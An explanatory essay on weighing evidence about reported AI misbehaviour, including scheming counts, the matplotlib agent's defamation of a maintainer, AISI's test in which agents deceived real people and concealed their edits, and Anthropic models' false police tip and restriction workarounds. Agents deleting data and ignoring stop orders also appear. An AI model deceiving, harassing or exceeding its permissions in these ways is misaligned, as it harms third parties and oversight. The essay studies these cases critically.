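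Shambaugh then obtained data on the account's activity. It had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. He considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is very good evidence that software was doing the work, because a person would have had to stop and sleep. It is much weaker evidence that nobody had told the agent to attack him, since an operator could have put that in its instructions at the start or sent one message in the eighth hour without changing the pattern. A commenter on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), a blog post about the case, similarly objected that nobody could know the agent was autonomous without seeing its prompt.

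The agent's own account was unhelpful. It wrote that after the incident its operator had told it to stop wasting time arguing with maintainers, but also that it had deployed itself and given itself that guidance. Shambaugh sensibly advised people not to give this much weight.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to free software. He had run it on an isolated machine and switched between several AI models, which makes it harder to tell which company's model wrote the post. The Decoder reported that he apologised and said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before it appeared. He also released the agent's instructions, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues say were not explicitly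 designed to produce such behaviour.

The operator's denial is weak evidence, because a guilty operator would have denied it too. The fact that he came forward is stronger evidence. Suppose half of innocent operators would have come forward with a denial, but only a fifth of guilty ones, who were safer keeping quiet. His coming forward would then be 2.5 times as likely if he were innocent, which would raise a reader's estimate that nobody told the agent to attack from 60% to 79%. The instructions also suggest that nobody did, but they come from an anonymous man with an interest in the answer, and a reader would need to know that they match the version in use when the agent wrote the post.

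The case for scheming is weakest on concealment, because the agent published the attack openly and posted a link to it where Shambaugh would see it. However, some users reported that it resubmitted its code under a different persona, which might count as concealment. The agent's goal could have been to shame Shambaugh into accepting the code he had refused. The attack could also just be the kind of text a model produces when it has been writing as an opinionated programmer and its code is rejected.

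Anyone who cites the case as evidence that AI systems harass people *unprompted* needs to know whether a person ordered the agent to do it. Shambaugh argued that this hardly matters, because an agent that obeys such an order makes harassment easy and untraceable. He is right that people need protection in either case.

The technology site Ars Technica published an article with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he had never written, then withdrew it and admitted that AI had fabricated them. Shambaugh reported that some people took the withdrawal to mean that the story itself was false. The invented quotations were a reason to trust that article less, but they were not evidence about whether the agent wrote the attack.

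Posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, are much harder to judge. Some alarmed readers, who thought agents were plotting or scheming, while sceptics suspected that humans had written the posts or told agents to write them. *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook* describes an agent that Spinner and Illingworth built to study trends there and collect votes. They also found a post near the top of the rankings, with more than 26,000 votes, whose author apologised for tricking other agents into voting for it. Either an agent or its owner might have thought of the trick. The post's wording is about equally likely in both cases, so a reader would need something like the 59 hours of activity data to judge which it was.

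### How researchers counted the posts

The matplotlib attack received the highest score of any incident in *Scheming in the wild*. To find such incidents, Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X for posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained either a word suggesting scheming or an expression of alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. They found 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline posts, reduced these to 183,420 "incident reports". A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each report from 0 to 9, and 895 received at least 5. After merging posts about the same event, the researchers had 698 incidents.

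| Score | What the post contains (paraphrased) | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing relevant, or a joke, advertisement or hypothetical | – |
| 1 | an obvious error, misunderstanding or deliberate misuse | – |
| 2 | a claim without evidence | – |
| 3 | some evidence, but an innocent explanation is at least as plausible | – |
| 4 | unusual behaviour with evidence, but unclear context or plausible innocent explanations | – |
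| 5 | clear evidence, with innocent explanations less plausible, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the credibility in some doubt | 516 |
| 6 | strong evidence of limited behaviour, such as one unexpected action | 152 |
| 7 | strong, verifiable evidence of several strategic steps or notable concealment | 29 |
| 8 | as for 7, but more severe, more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
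| 9 | unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

Almost three quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5. That score is roughly a finding on the balance of probabilities, but it is based only on the user's account and whatever evidence the user chose to post. An incident can also score 5 without scheming, because either misalignment (doing something the user or developer did not intend) or concealment is enough on its own. The researchers therefore call these incidents "scheming-related", but people can easily drop that qualification when they repeat the number 698.

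The scale has the same fault as the single confidence label in intelligence reports, because it mixes the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the act. An incident may score 5 because the screenshot is doubtful or because the system did something trivial, and the total doesn't show which. The researchers say they meant the scores as a guide to which incidents deserve further investigation, which is a better use for them.

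The most harmful cases were often not the best evidence of scheming. One coding agent destroyed a live system that held two and a half years of students' work. Another misunderstood a request to clear some temporary files and wiped an entire drive. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that poor understanding may explain such cases better than hidden aims. They found no examples of systems deliberately failing tests or faking good behaviour during training, but ordinary users would not be able to see either.

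To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts themselves. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, a statistic that penalises large disagreements more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with their combined score was 0.77, the highest of nine models. The average of two people's scores is less erratic than either person's, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model is a better judge than the experts.

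The check shows that the model rates posts much as experts do, but neither the model nor the experts verified what the posts claimed. The model selected 895 of 183,420 posts, or about one in 200. If it wrongly gave a 5 to one irrelevant post in 500, about 365 of the 895 would be irrelevant. A sample of 52 posts is too small to detect an error rate that low, especially since the researchers had picked many of them as examples of the behaviours they were looking for.

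The researchers correctly counted 112 posts about the biggest story, in which an agent deleted hundreds of a user's emails and ignored repeated orders to stop, as one incident. But they counted five posts about the coding service Replit as five incidents, although by their own description two were later reports of events already on the list and one was a round-up. One of the events, the deletion of a company's database, seems to be the one Fortune covered in July 2025, before the study period began. A few such errors hardly affect the total of 698, but they show that the count of unique incidents is approximate.

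### Why the number rose

The researchers counted 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, or 4.9 times as many. Incident reports, meaning all the posts that passed the first screening, increased only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general increased about 1.3-fold. The rise in incidents is far too large to be due to chance. The researchers' model puts growth in incidents at about 27% a month after adjusting for the growth in both kinds of post, compared with 47% without this adjustment.

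That rules out the idea that people were simply talking more about AI. At least three other explanations remain: systems misbehaved more often per hour of use, people used them for more hours, or users got better at documenting what went wrong. The number of reported incidents depends on the product of these three factors. If the use of agents tripled and users became 1.7 times as likely to post good evidence, the count would rise 5.1 times without any change in how the systems behaved. If use only doubled, with the same change in posting, misbehaviour per hour would have to rise by about 44% to produce the observed increase.

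Use certainly could have grown that fast. OpenClaw and several new models built for agent work came out during those five months. A move from chatbots to agents would also raise the share of posts that scored 5 or more, because a deleted folder is clearer evidence than a strange answer. The comparison with all incident reports can't correct for this, since many of those were about chatbots. Publicity may also have prompted more reports. After the story of the deleted emails spread in late February, other people who had lost data knew their losses were worth posting about, much as a newspaper story prompts doctors to report old side effects.

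Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention most of these possibilities and say that their method cannot measure how prone a system is to scheming. Measuring that would require knowing how many sessions went normally, and only the companies have those figures. The number of incidents probably did rise, if only because many more agents were in use, but whether the risk per hour of use was higher in March than in October is still an open question.

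The researchers also think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count, because many users don't notice incidents, don't post about them or aren't allowed to. The gap is likely to be widest for successful concealment, which leaves users with no evidence to post.

### Later counts and incident databases

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has continued its count through the Loss of Control Observatory, a project with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (The News International, 2026) reports that the project recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the number for June, and describes this as a "record pace". But the original study had already found 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, and both figures work out at about ten a day. July may be the record for a calendar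 month, but if the method has stayed the same, these figures suggest little growth since the early spring.

June also seems to have been unusually quiet. Eastern Eye (2026) reported more than 1,600 incidents so far in 2026, an average of at least 200 a month to the end of August, but June had only a little over 150. Comparing July with June therefore makes the increase look larger than comparing July with the rest of the year would. Most of the 2026 cases came from software developers, so the count is weak evidence of how AI behaves in a hospital or a school.

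The July figure also appears in *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in a database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The entry does not corroborate the figure, because it summarises news coverage of the Observatory's own figures. An AI system wrote the summary, and its explanation lists "injury to persons via cyberattacks" among the harms, although The News International's article mentions no injured person.

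Incident databases mostly work from the news. The OECD's monitor searches more than 150,000 articles a day for incidents, according to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. In July 2026 it listed about 16,358 incidents and hazards, but one entry that month was an open letter from economists about job losses, so the total does not show how often AI systems disobey people. The separate AI Incident Database is much smaller. It added about 100 incidents, numbered 1153 to 1253, from August to October 2025, on subjects that included organised crime, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025).

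Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database had only a small fraction of their cases. They blame its reliance on news stories, since journalists have little reason to cover a deleted folder. That criticism is fair, but news stories, unlike posts on X, have usually been reviewed by an editor. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* adds scores for the severity of harm and an assessment of how good the information is. That assessment is more useful than the severity score for judging whether a particular incident happened.

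### Anecdotes and apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. In a famous example, the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". She might have invented a name for the swan, or she might have been signing separately for the water and the bird. To find out, researchers would have needed a record of all the other pairs of signs she made, including the ones that meant nothing.

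Summerfield and colleagues thought that work on scheming was repeating the mistake by relying on striking anecdotes and reading human motives into them. They also complained that researchers often set up experiments that encouraged bad behaviour, tested few clear hypotheses, and treated proof that a system *could* do something as proof that it tended to.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that experiments on scheming have these weaknesses and offer posts from users as a partial remedy. Nobody designed the situations in these posts to tempt a system into misbehaving, and a system doing ordinary work for a user is not in a test it might recognise. Cases from normal use also give some indication of what systems tend to do and can suggest hypotheses to test in a laboratory.

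Users' reports are a good answer to the complaint about artificial experiments but a poor one to the complaint about anecdotes, because a screenshot on X is an anecdote that somebody picked for being striking. Suppose agents carry out 100 million tasks a month, and one in a million accidentally produces a log that looks like deliberate deceit. Users would then have 100 alarming logs to post every month, even if no system ever deceived anyone on purpose.

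Users do not post the sessions in which nothing happened, and how much that matters depends on the claim. A single case with a full log and known instructions would refute the claim that AI systems misbehave in this way only in laboratories. The matplotlib case comes close to that for an unprompted attack on a person, though not for a hidden one. Claims about how common such behaviour is, or how fast it is growing, also need a record of the uneventful sessions.

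## Reports of AI misbehaviour from developers, evaluators and insiders

An AI developer has records that a user's screenshot leaves out, including the instructions the model received and the many sessions in which nothing went wrong. The developer also chooses which of these records the public sees. Outside evaluators and employees may see some of them, but they also have interests that may affect what they report.

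A source's stake in a claim matters because it affects how likely the source would be to make that claim if it were false. But a stake does not make a report false, and almost all reports come from sources that have one, so ignoring those sources would leave a reader with very little evidence.

### Admissions, denials and inside accounts

| Source | Why it might make the statement even if it were false | What it may leave out |
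|---|---|---|
| a developer's admission | to look honest, or to get ahead of a worse story | cases its search missed; who was affected |
| a developer's denial | the truth would cost it customers and invite lawsuits | a weaker accusation that it cannot deny |
| an evaluator's finding | its standing depends on finding dangers, and its own test may have caused the behaviour | anything the developer removed or never let it see |
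| an anonymous employee's account | a grievance, or a wish to shift blame | the employee's own part in the events |

American courts admit some hearsay because the statement damaged the person who made it, and people seldom tell lies that damage themselves. This reasoning covers only the damaging part of a statement. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent police a false tip about a murder. That admission hurt the company, so the reasoning applies to it, but not to the company's favourable description of the impact as "minimal".

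Suppose a developer would admit to an incident of AI misbehaviour in half of the cases where it happened and in one in 1,000 where it did not. The admission then has a likelihood ratio of 500. If the developer would call the impact minimal in 95% of cases where it was minimal and 70% of cases where it was not, that claim has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4.

A company can also benefit from admitting that its model misbehaved, since a model that broke into a server must be fairly capable. This motive is more likely to lead the company to slant its account of a real break-in than to invent one, because it would also have to invent a victim.

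A developer's denial is weak evidence that an accusation is false. If a developer denies 95% of false accusations and 70% of true ones, its denial lowers the probability that an accusation is true from 50% to 42%. A denial deserves more weight when it includes something that outsiders can check, such as a log.

Anonymous accounts often suit the person giving them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes "a source familiar with the matter", who said that the companies involved in some tests had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. This explanation may be true, but it spreads the blame, so it would have suited anyone who helped set up the tests. Axios did not say which side the source was on.

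### The drone that "killed" its operator

An insider who gives a name and rank can still be wrong. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. Hamilton said that a human operator sometimes told the drone to hold fire, and that it "killed" the operator for getting in the way. He said that after its trainers taught it not to do that, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's messages.

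The society printed the story in a summary of the conference, and news organisations around the world repeated it. An Air Force spokesperson then denied that the service had run such a simulation. Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken. He said the story was a thought experiment from outside the military and that the Air Force had never carried it out.

Readers had some reason to believe the original version, because Hamilton's job gave him access to such tests and the summary quoted him as if he had taken part. But all those articles came from one summary of one talk, so they counted as a single report. The summary gave no date, project name or result that anyone could look up.

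Hamilton's retraction is convincing, even though the Air Force would probably have denied an embarrassing test that had happened and he, as a serving officer, had reason to agree with the denial. The retraction made him look careless, and no record or colleague appears to have supported his original account since.

Hamilton added that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He may be right that badly chosen rewards could lead to it, but his story doesn't strengthen that argument, and it is no evidence that an AI system has ever behaved this way.

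### The AI Security Institute's August 2026 report

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They found that AI agents working on a simulated hacking challenge had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI, which had records of the incident, published its findings a week later.

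The counts below come from AISI's *Incident Report*, except that the nine runs for Anthropic's model are the ten affected runs minus OpenAI's one.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented people to vouch for the code and contacted real people under false identities. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

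The table is weak evidence about how the two models compare, and it does not show that Mythos 5 misbehaves in 21% of such runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, because the runs were not independent. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. That mistake cannot be the whole explanation, because agents acted the same way in other runs where they had what they needed. Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the internet access and missing filters (Willison,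 2026). If he is right, the attacks are poor evidence about ordinary use, where the filters are on.

"The AI schemed" combines several separate claims, and one of them, concealment, is unusually well supported here. An agent that edits its own posts after a challenge and has an invented colleague defend it is hiding something. AISI reported mixed evidence on whether the agent thought the people it was fooling were real. If it took the maintainer for a character in the exercise, it was bluffing in a game, which is much less alarming than knowingly deceiving a stranger, although the maintainer would have received the same messages either way.

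AISI has an interest in dramatic findings, because it exists to find dangerous behaviour and such findings help to justify its budget. But it also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider giving agents open internet access, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Those admissions are easy to believe because they make AISI look bad. GitHub, which hosted the software project, confirmed that the agents had broken its rules. It also helped AISI remove what the agents had left there, which was sensible but gave outsiders less to inspect.

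Neither developer disputed the events. Anthropic told Axios that it was running its own investigation and that the incident showed the need for a wider discussion of how to test capable agents safely. According to the Vietnamese outlet VTC News, Anthropic also stressed that the testers had removed safeguards and had not restricted internet access. OpenAI confirmed that its model's two actions had gone beyond the test. The companies' emphasis on the test conditions is fair, since AISI accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour, but they would probably have made the same point however badly the models had behaved.

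Anthropic added that there was no evidence of an escape from a secure environment. That was true, but AISI had not alleged an escape and had ruled one out in its own report. A reader who saw only the denial might think Anthropic had rebutted the main accusation.

The retellings introduced new errors:

- Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* has a misleading headline. AISI had told the agents to solve a hacking challenge. What nobody had asked for was the deception and the real targets.
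- IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology, attributed 15 of 17 actions to Mythos 5 instead of 17 of 19.
- Noqta's *UK AI Security Institute* (2026) credited OpenAI with calling the behaviour "novel" and "potentially deceptive". Those words are in AISI's report, so OpenAI was at most repeating them, and they are not an independent admission.

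A reader could be nearly certain on the first day that the agents had done these things, because AISI, both developers and GitHub had different interests and none of them disputed it. Anthropic confirmed the main facts again on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), while its analysis was still under way. AISI said it intended to have METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review the case, but had not yet settled the review's scope.

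### Anthropic's October 2026 report

Police in Philadelphia announced on 9 October 2026 that an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a public website. Anthropic had not commented when Pitas reported this for Reuters. The police said that the company blamed an automated testing process, and that their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

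A reader of that first story could be almost sure that the tip existed and was false. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that police found the tip in their own records after Anthropic told them about it. But the reader did not know the model's instructions, so could not tell whether the model had disobeyed an order or followed one.

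Later that day Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had been asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the model's rules, which barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms.

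The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic thought the model was producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone, but said further analysis might change this view.

That reading favours Anthropic, but the tip supports it. The model asked police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty. A message meant to mislead detectives would work better if they could reply to it. The rules against entering personal data explain the empty fields as well as a wish to stay anonymous would. The model certainly made a false statement, but there is little evidence that it planned to deceive.

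| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | the model submits the tip | police, from their own records |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | only Anthropic; police repeated its account |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies police | both |
| 8 October | the two sides meet | both |
| 9 October | the police statement and Anthropic's report appear | anyone |

CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) both carried the police account. That account does not confirm the September date, because police had no way of knowing when somebody at Anthropic first read the transcript.

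*Claude Calls The Cops* (2026), an openly hostile article from Freedom Bunker, points out that Anthropic dated its notice to 8 October, while police dated it to 7 October. Both dates could be right if the company made contact on the 7th and shared the details at the meeting.

Police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell anyone in Philadelphia. If the September date is right, the company's main failure was that it had not been looking. If the date is wrong, the company may have kept quiet for longer, which would be worse.

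The false tip was one of many cases, which Anthropic sorted into four groups:

- A model exploited a flaw in software on a university's server to finish a calculation.
- Models submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including a government one, when they should not have.
- Models worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- Models got around limits on a tool that Anthropic gave them for fetching web pages.

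Anthropic described most of this as "persistence", meaning that a model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task. Some cases look more like mistakes. According to Search Engine Journal, Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the final submission of a form in one test, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly because they asked not to be named. Those are good reasons, but they mean that outsiders can confirm a case only if the affected party comes forward, as Philadelphia's police and the State Department did. Outsiders cannot check the account of the university's server.

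The State Department told reporters that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications, none of which the department had processed. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) dated 19 of them to August and one to May, without giving years. Most readers would have assumed both were in 2026. The next day, PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dated the 19 to August 2025. If that is right, more than a year passed before the department heard about those 19. The visa applications may be the government forms in Anthropic's report, but the company did not name the agency.

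A small error in Khaleej Times shows why the original is worth reading. In a story from the news agency AFP, the paper listed the White House among the organisations affected by the incidents, but Anthropic had written only that it had briefed the White House.

Officials also used stronger language than the company. In a statement that Curi and colleagues published in full, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI, called the incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. Fraud normally requires intent to deceive. Neither the police statement nor Anthropic's report establishes that intent, and the officials gave no further evidence.

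### What a company's search can miss

Anthropic said it had found no further incidents as severe as the break-ins it disclosed in the summer. How much weight that statement deserves depends on how well Anthropic searched.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, from January. The first scan had left out transcripts from a set of tests that also turned out to have internet access, and the company noticed the omission only while gathering material for METR.

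The first search found three of the four incidents now known. Suppose the later, wider search had the same 75% chance of finding another serious incident if there was one. A reader who had thought another incident 50% likely should lower that to 20% if the search found none. The first search missed the fourth incident because it covered the wrong set of transcripts, so checking that set more carefully would not have helped.

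Outsiders have sometimes found what a company did not disclose. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the Nightingale Collective found about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Anyone could have written that in a post, so it was weak evidence of the agents' origin, and OpenAI's later confirmation was much stronger evidence. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout* also mentions investigators who found that OpenAI's agents had communicated through more than ten previously undisclosed websites.

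According to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, the research group Transluce recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on the US Education Department's website by agents "presumably" connected to OpenAI. "Presumably" applies only to the connection with OpenAI, and the attack and the connection each need their own evidence.

### What embedded evaluators may publish

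Developers have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which should make it harder to leave things out of reports, though how much harder depends on the contract. The terms below come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| Evaluator | Access | Right to publish | What the developer can do |
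|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | six staff with access like an employee's | its own reports | require narrow redactions, but not veto a report |
| others at Anthropic | less than METR's | more limited than METR's | varies |
| METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | within a scope agreed with each | their own reports | redact confidential information and ask for delays |

METR therefore works under different terms at the two companies, so its name on a report does not always mean it had the same access. The terms can also vary by subject within one company. For the break-ins, Anthropic agreed to show METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it. IST noted that METR's review of an OpenAI incident that summer would be brief and cover only specific questions, not the root cause.

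A developer's power to redact an evaluator's report weakens a report of no misbehaviour much more than a report of misbehaviour, because the developer could have removed a true finding but could hardly have added a false one against itself. A report of no misbehaviour is reassuring only if the evaluator could have found a problem and published it.

It is better for a report to show where text has been removed than to omit it silently. Anthropic (2025) published a partly redacted report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, together with a review by METR. An evaluator who has read the full text can tell the public whether the missing passages would change the conclusion, without revealing what they contain. Delays in reporting matter much more to a city whose website the model has just used than to a reader studying the model's general behaviour.

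METR's staff have less power than the bank examiners Anthropic compared them to. Regulators station those examiners inside large banks with legal powers, and the bank cannot remove them, whereas METR has access only by agreement. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. But it also has a reputation to protect, and a company that threw out METR after a critical report would attract the attention it wanted to avoid.

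METR also keeps a public catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 involve both overreach and deception. METR scores the two separately, so readers can distinguish an agent that openly went too far from one that hid something minor.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also rely on what employees are willing to tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported two accounts of why.

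OpenAI called it a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

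Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising a real safety concern, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who annoy it. Evidence that someone broke a policy does not settle whether OpenAI fired them for breaking it.

Each side would probably say much the same if it were in the wrong. A company that had punished critics would cite confidentiality, because that would be a lawful reason to punish them. Employees who had mishandled secrets would have good reason to present themselves as whistleblowers. The statements alone should therefore change a neutral reader's view very little.

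It would help to have the policy as it stood at the time, the messages in question, and records of how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar information. METR must have seen at least some of what Korbak sent it, so it could confirm part of the story if its agreement allowed that. Korbak's account of the conversation with METR does not establish what Wang or Balesni did, and the three cases may not be alike.

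The researchers said in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, silence from OpenAI's staff is now weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. This is true even if the dismissals were justified, because colleagues may be frightened by what they think happened.

### Rules that let someone check

If a developer is legally required to report an incident and faces a fine for hiding it, the absence of a report is some evidence that there was no incident. Current rules impose this requirement for a narrow range of events.

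California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering them. The limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers deaths or injuries from tampering with a model or losing control of it, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Large developers that break the law face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

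The false murder tip fits none of these, and the agent that deceived a software maintainer in AISI's test apparently doesn't either. The deadline runs from discovery, so a company that takes 72 days to notice something and nine more days to report it would be on time.

The public would not see the reports, though state officials can check them. California exempts the reports from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymised summaries, which may not identify the company, starting in 2027.

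The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure and serious damage to property, so a tip that ended up in a spam folder would probably not count. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and impose fines. These powers are more useful for checking a claim than the duty to report, because an official who doubts a company's account can demand the evidence behind it. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, and lawyers could dispute which applies to a test that unexpectedly reached real websites.

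The White House demand of 9 October 2026 is broader and vaguer. The Super Intelligence Force told companies that they must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", and that this was "not optional". It told Anthropic to be open with the public as well as with the organisations affected. Read literally, the demand covers the false tip and perhaps every failed test. But the statement did not define an incident, set a deadline in days or name a penalty, as Curi and colleagues pointed out. Until the White House defines the term, readers can infer little from a company's silence, because the company may have decided that an event did not count.

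Whistleblower rules provide a second route. California protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a catastrophic danger, or a violation of the Act, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If a fired employee shows that such a report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. That could help settle a dispute like the one at OpenAI. However, the rules don't list private evaluators such as METR as protected recipients, so an employee who tells METR about a danger may have less protection than one who reports it to the attorney general.

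The EU's whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It too makes employers prove that they dismissed a whistleblower for other reasons. The AI Office also runs an encrypted channel that lets it ask anonymous sources follow-up questions, which it could not do with a single unsigned message.
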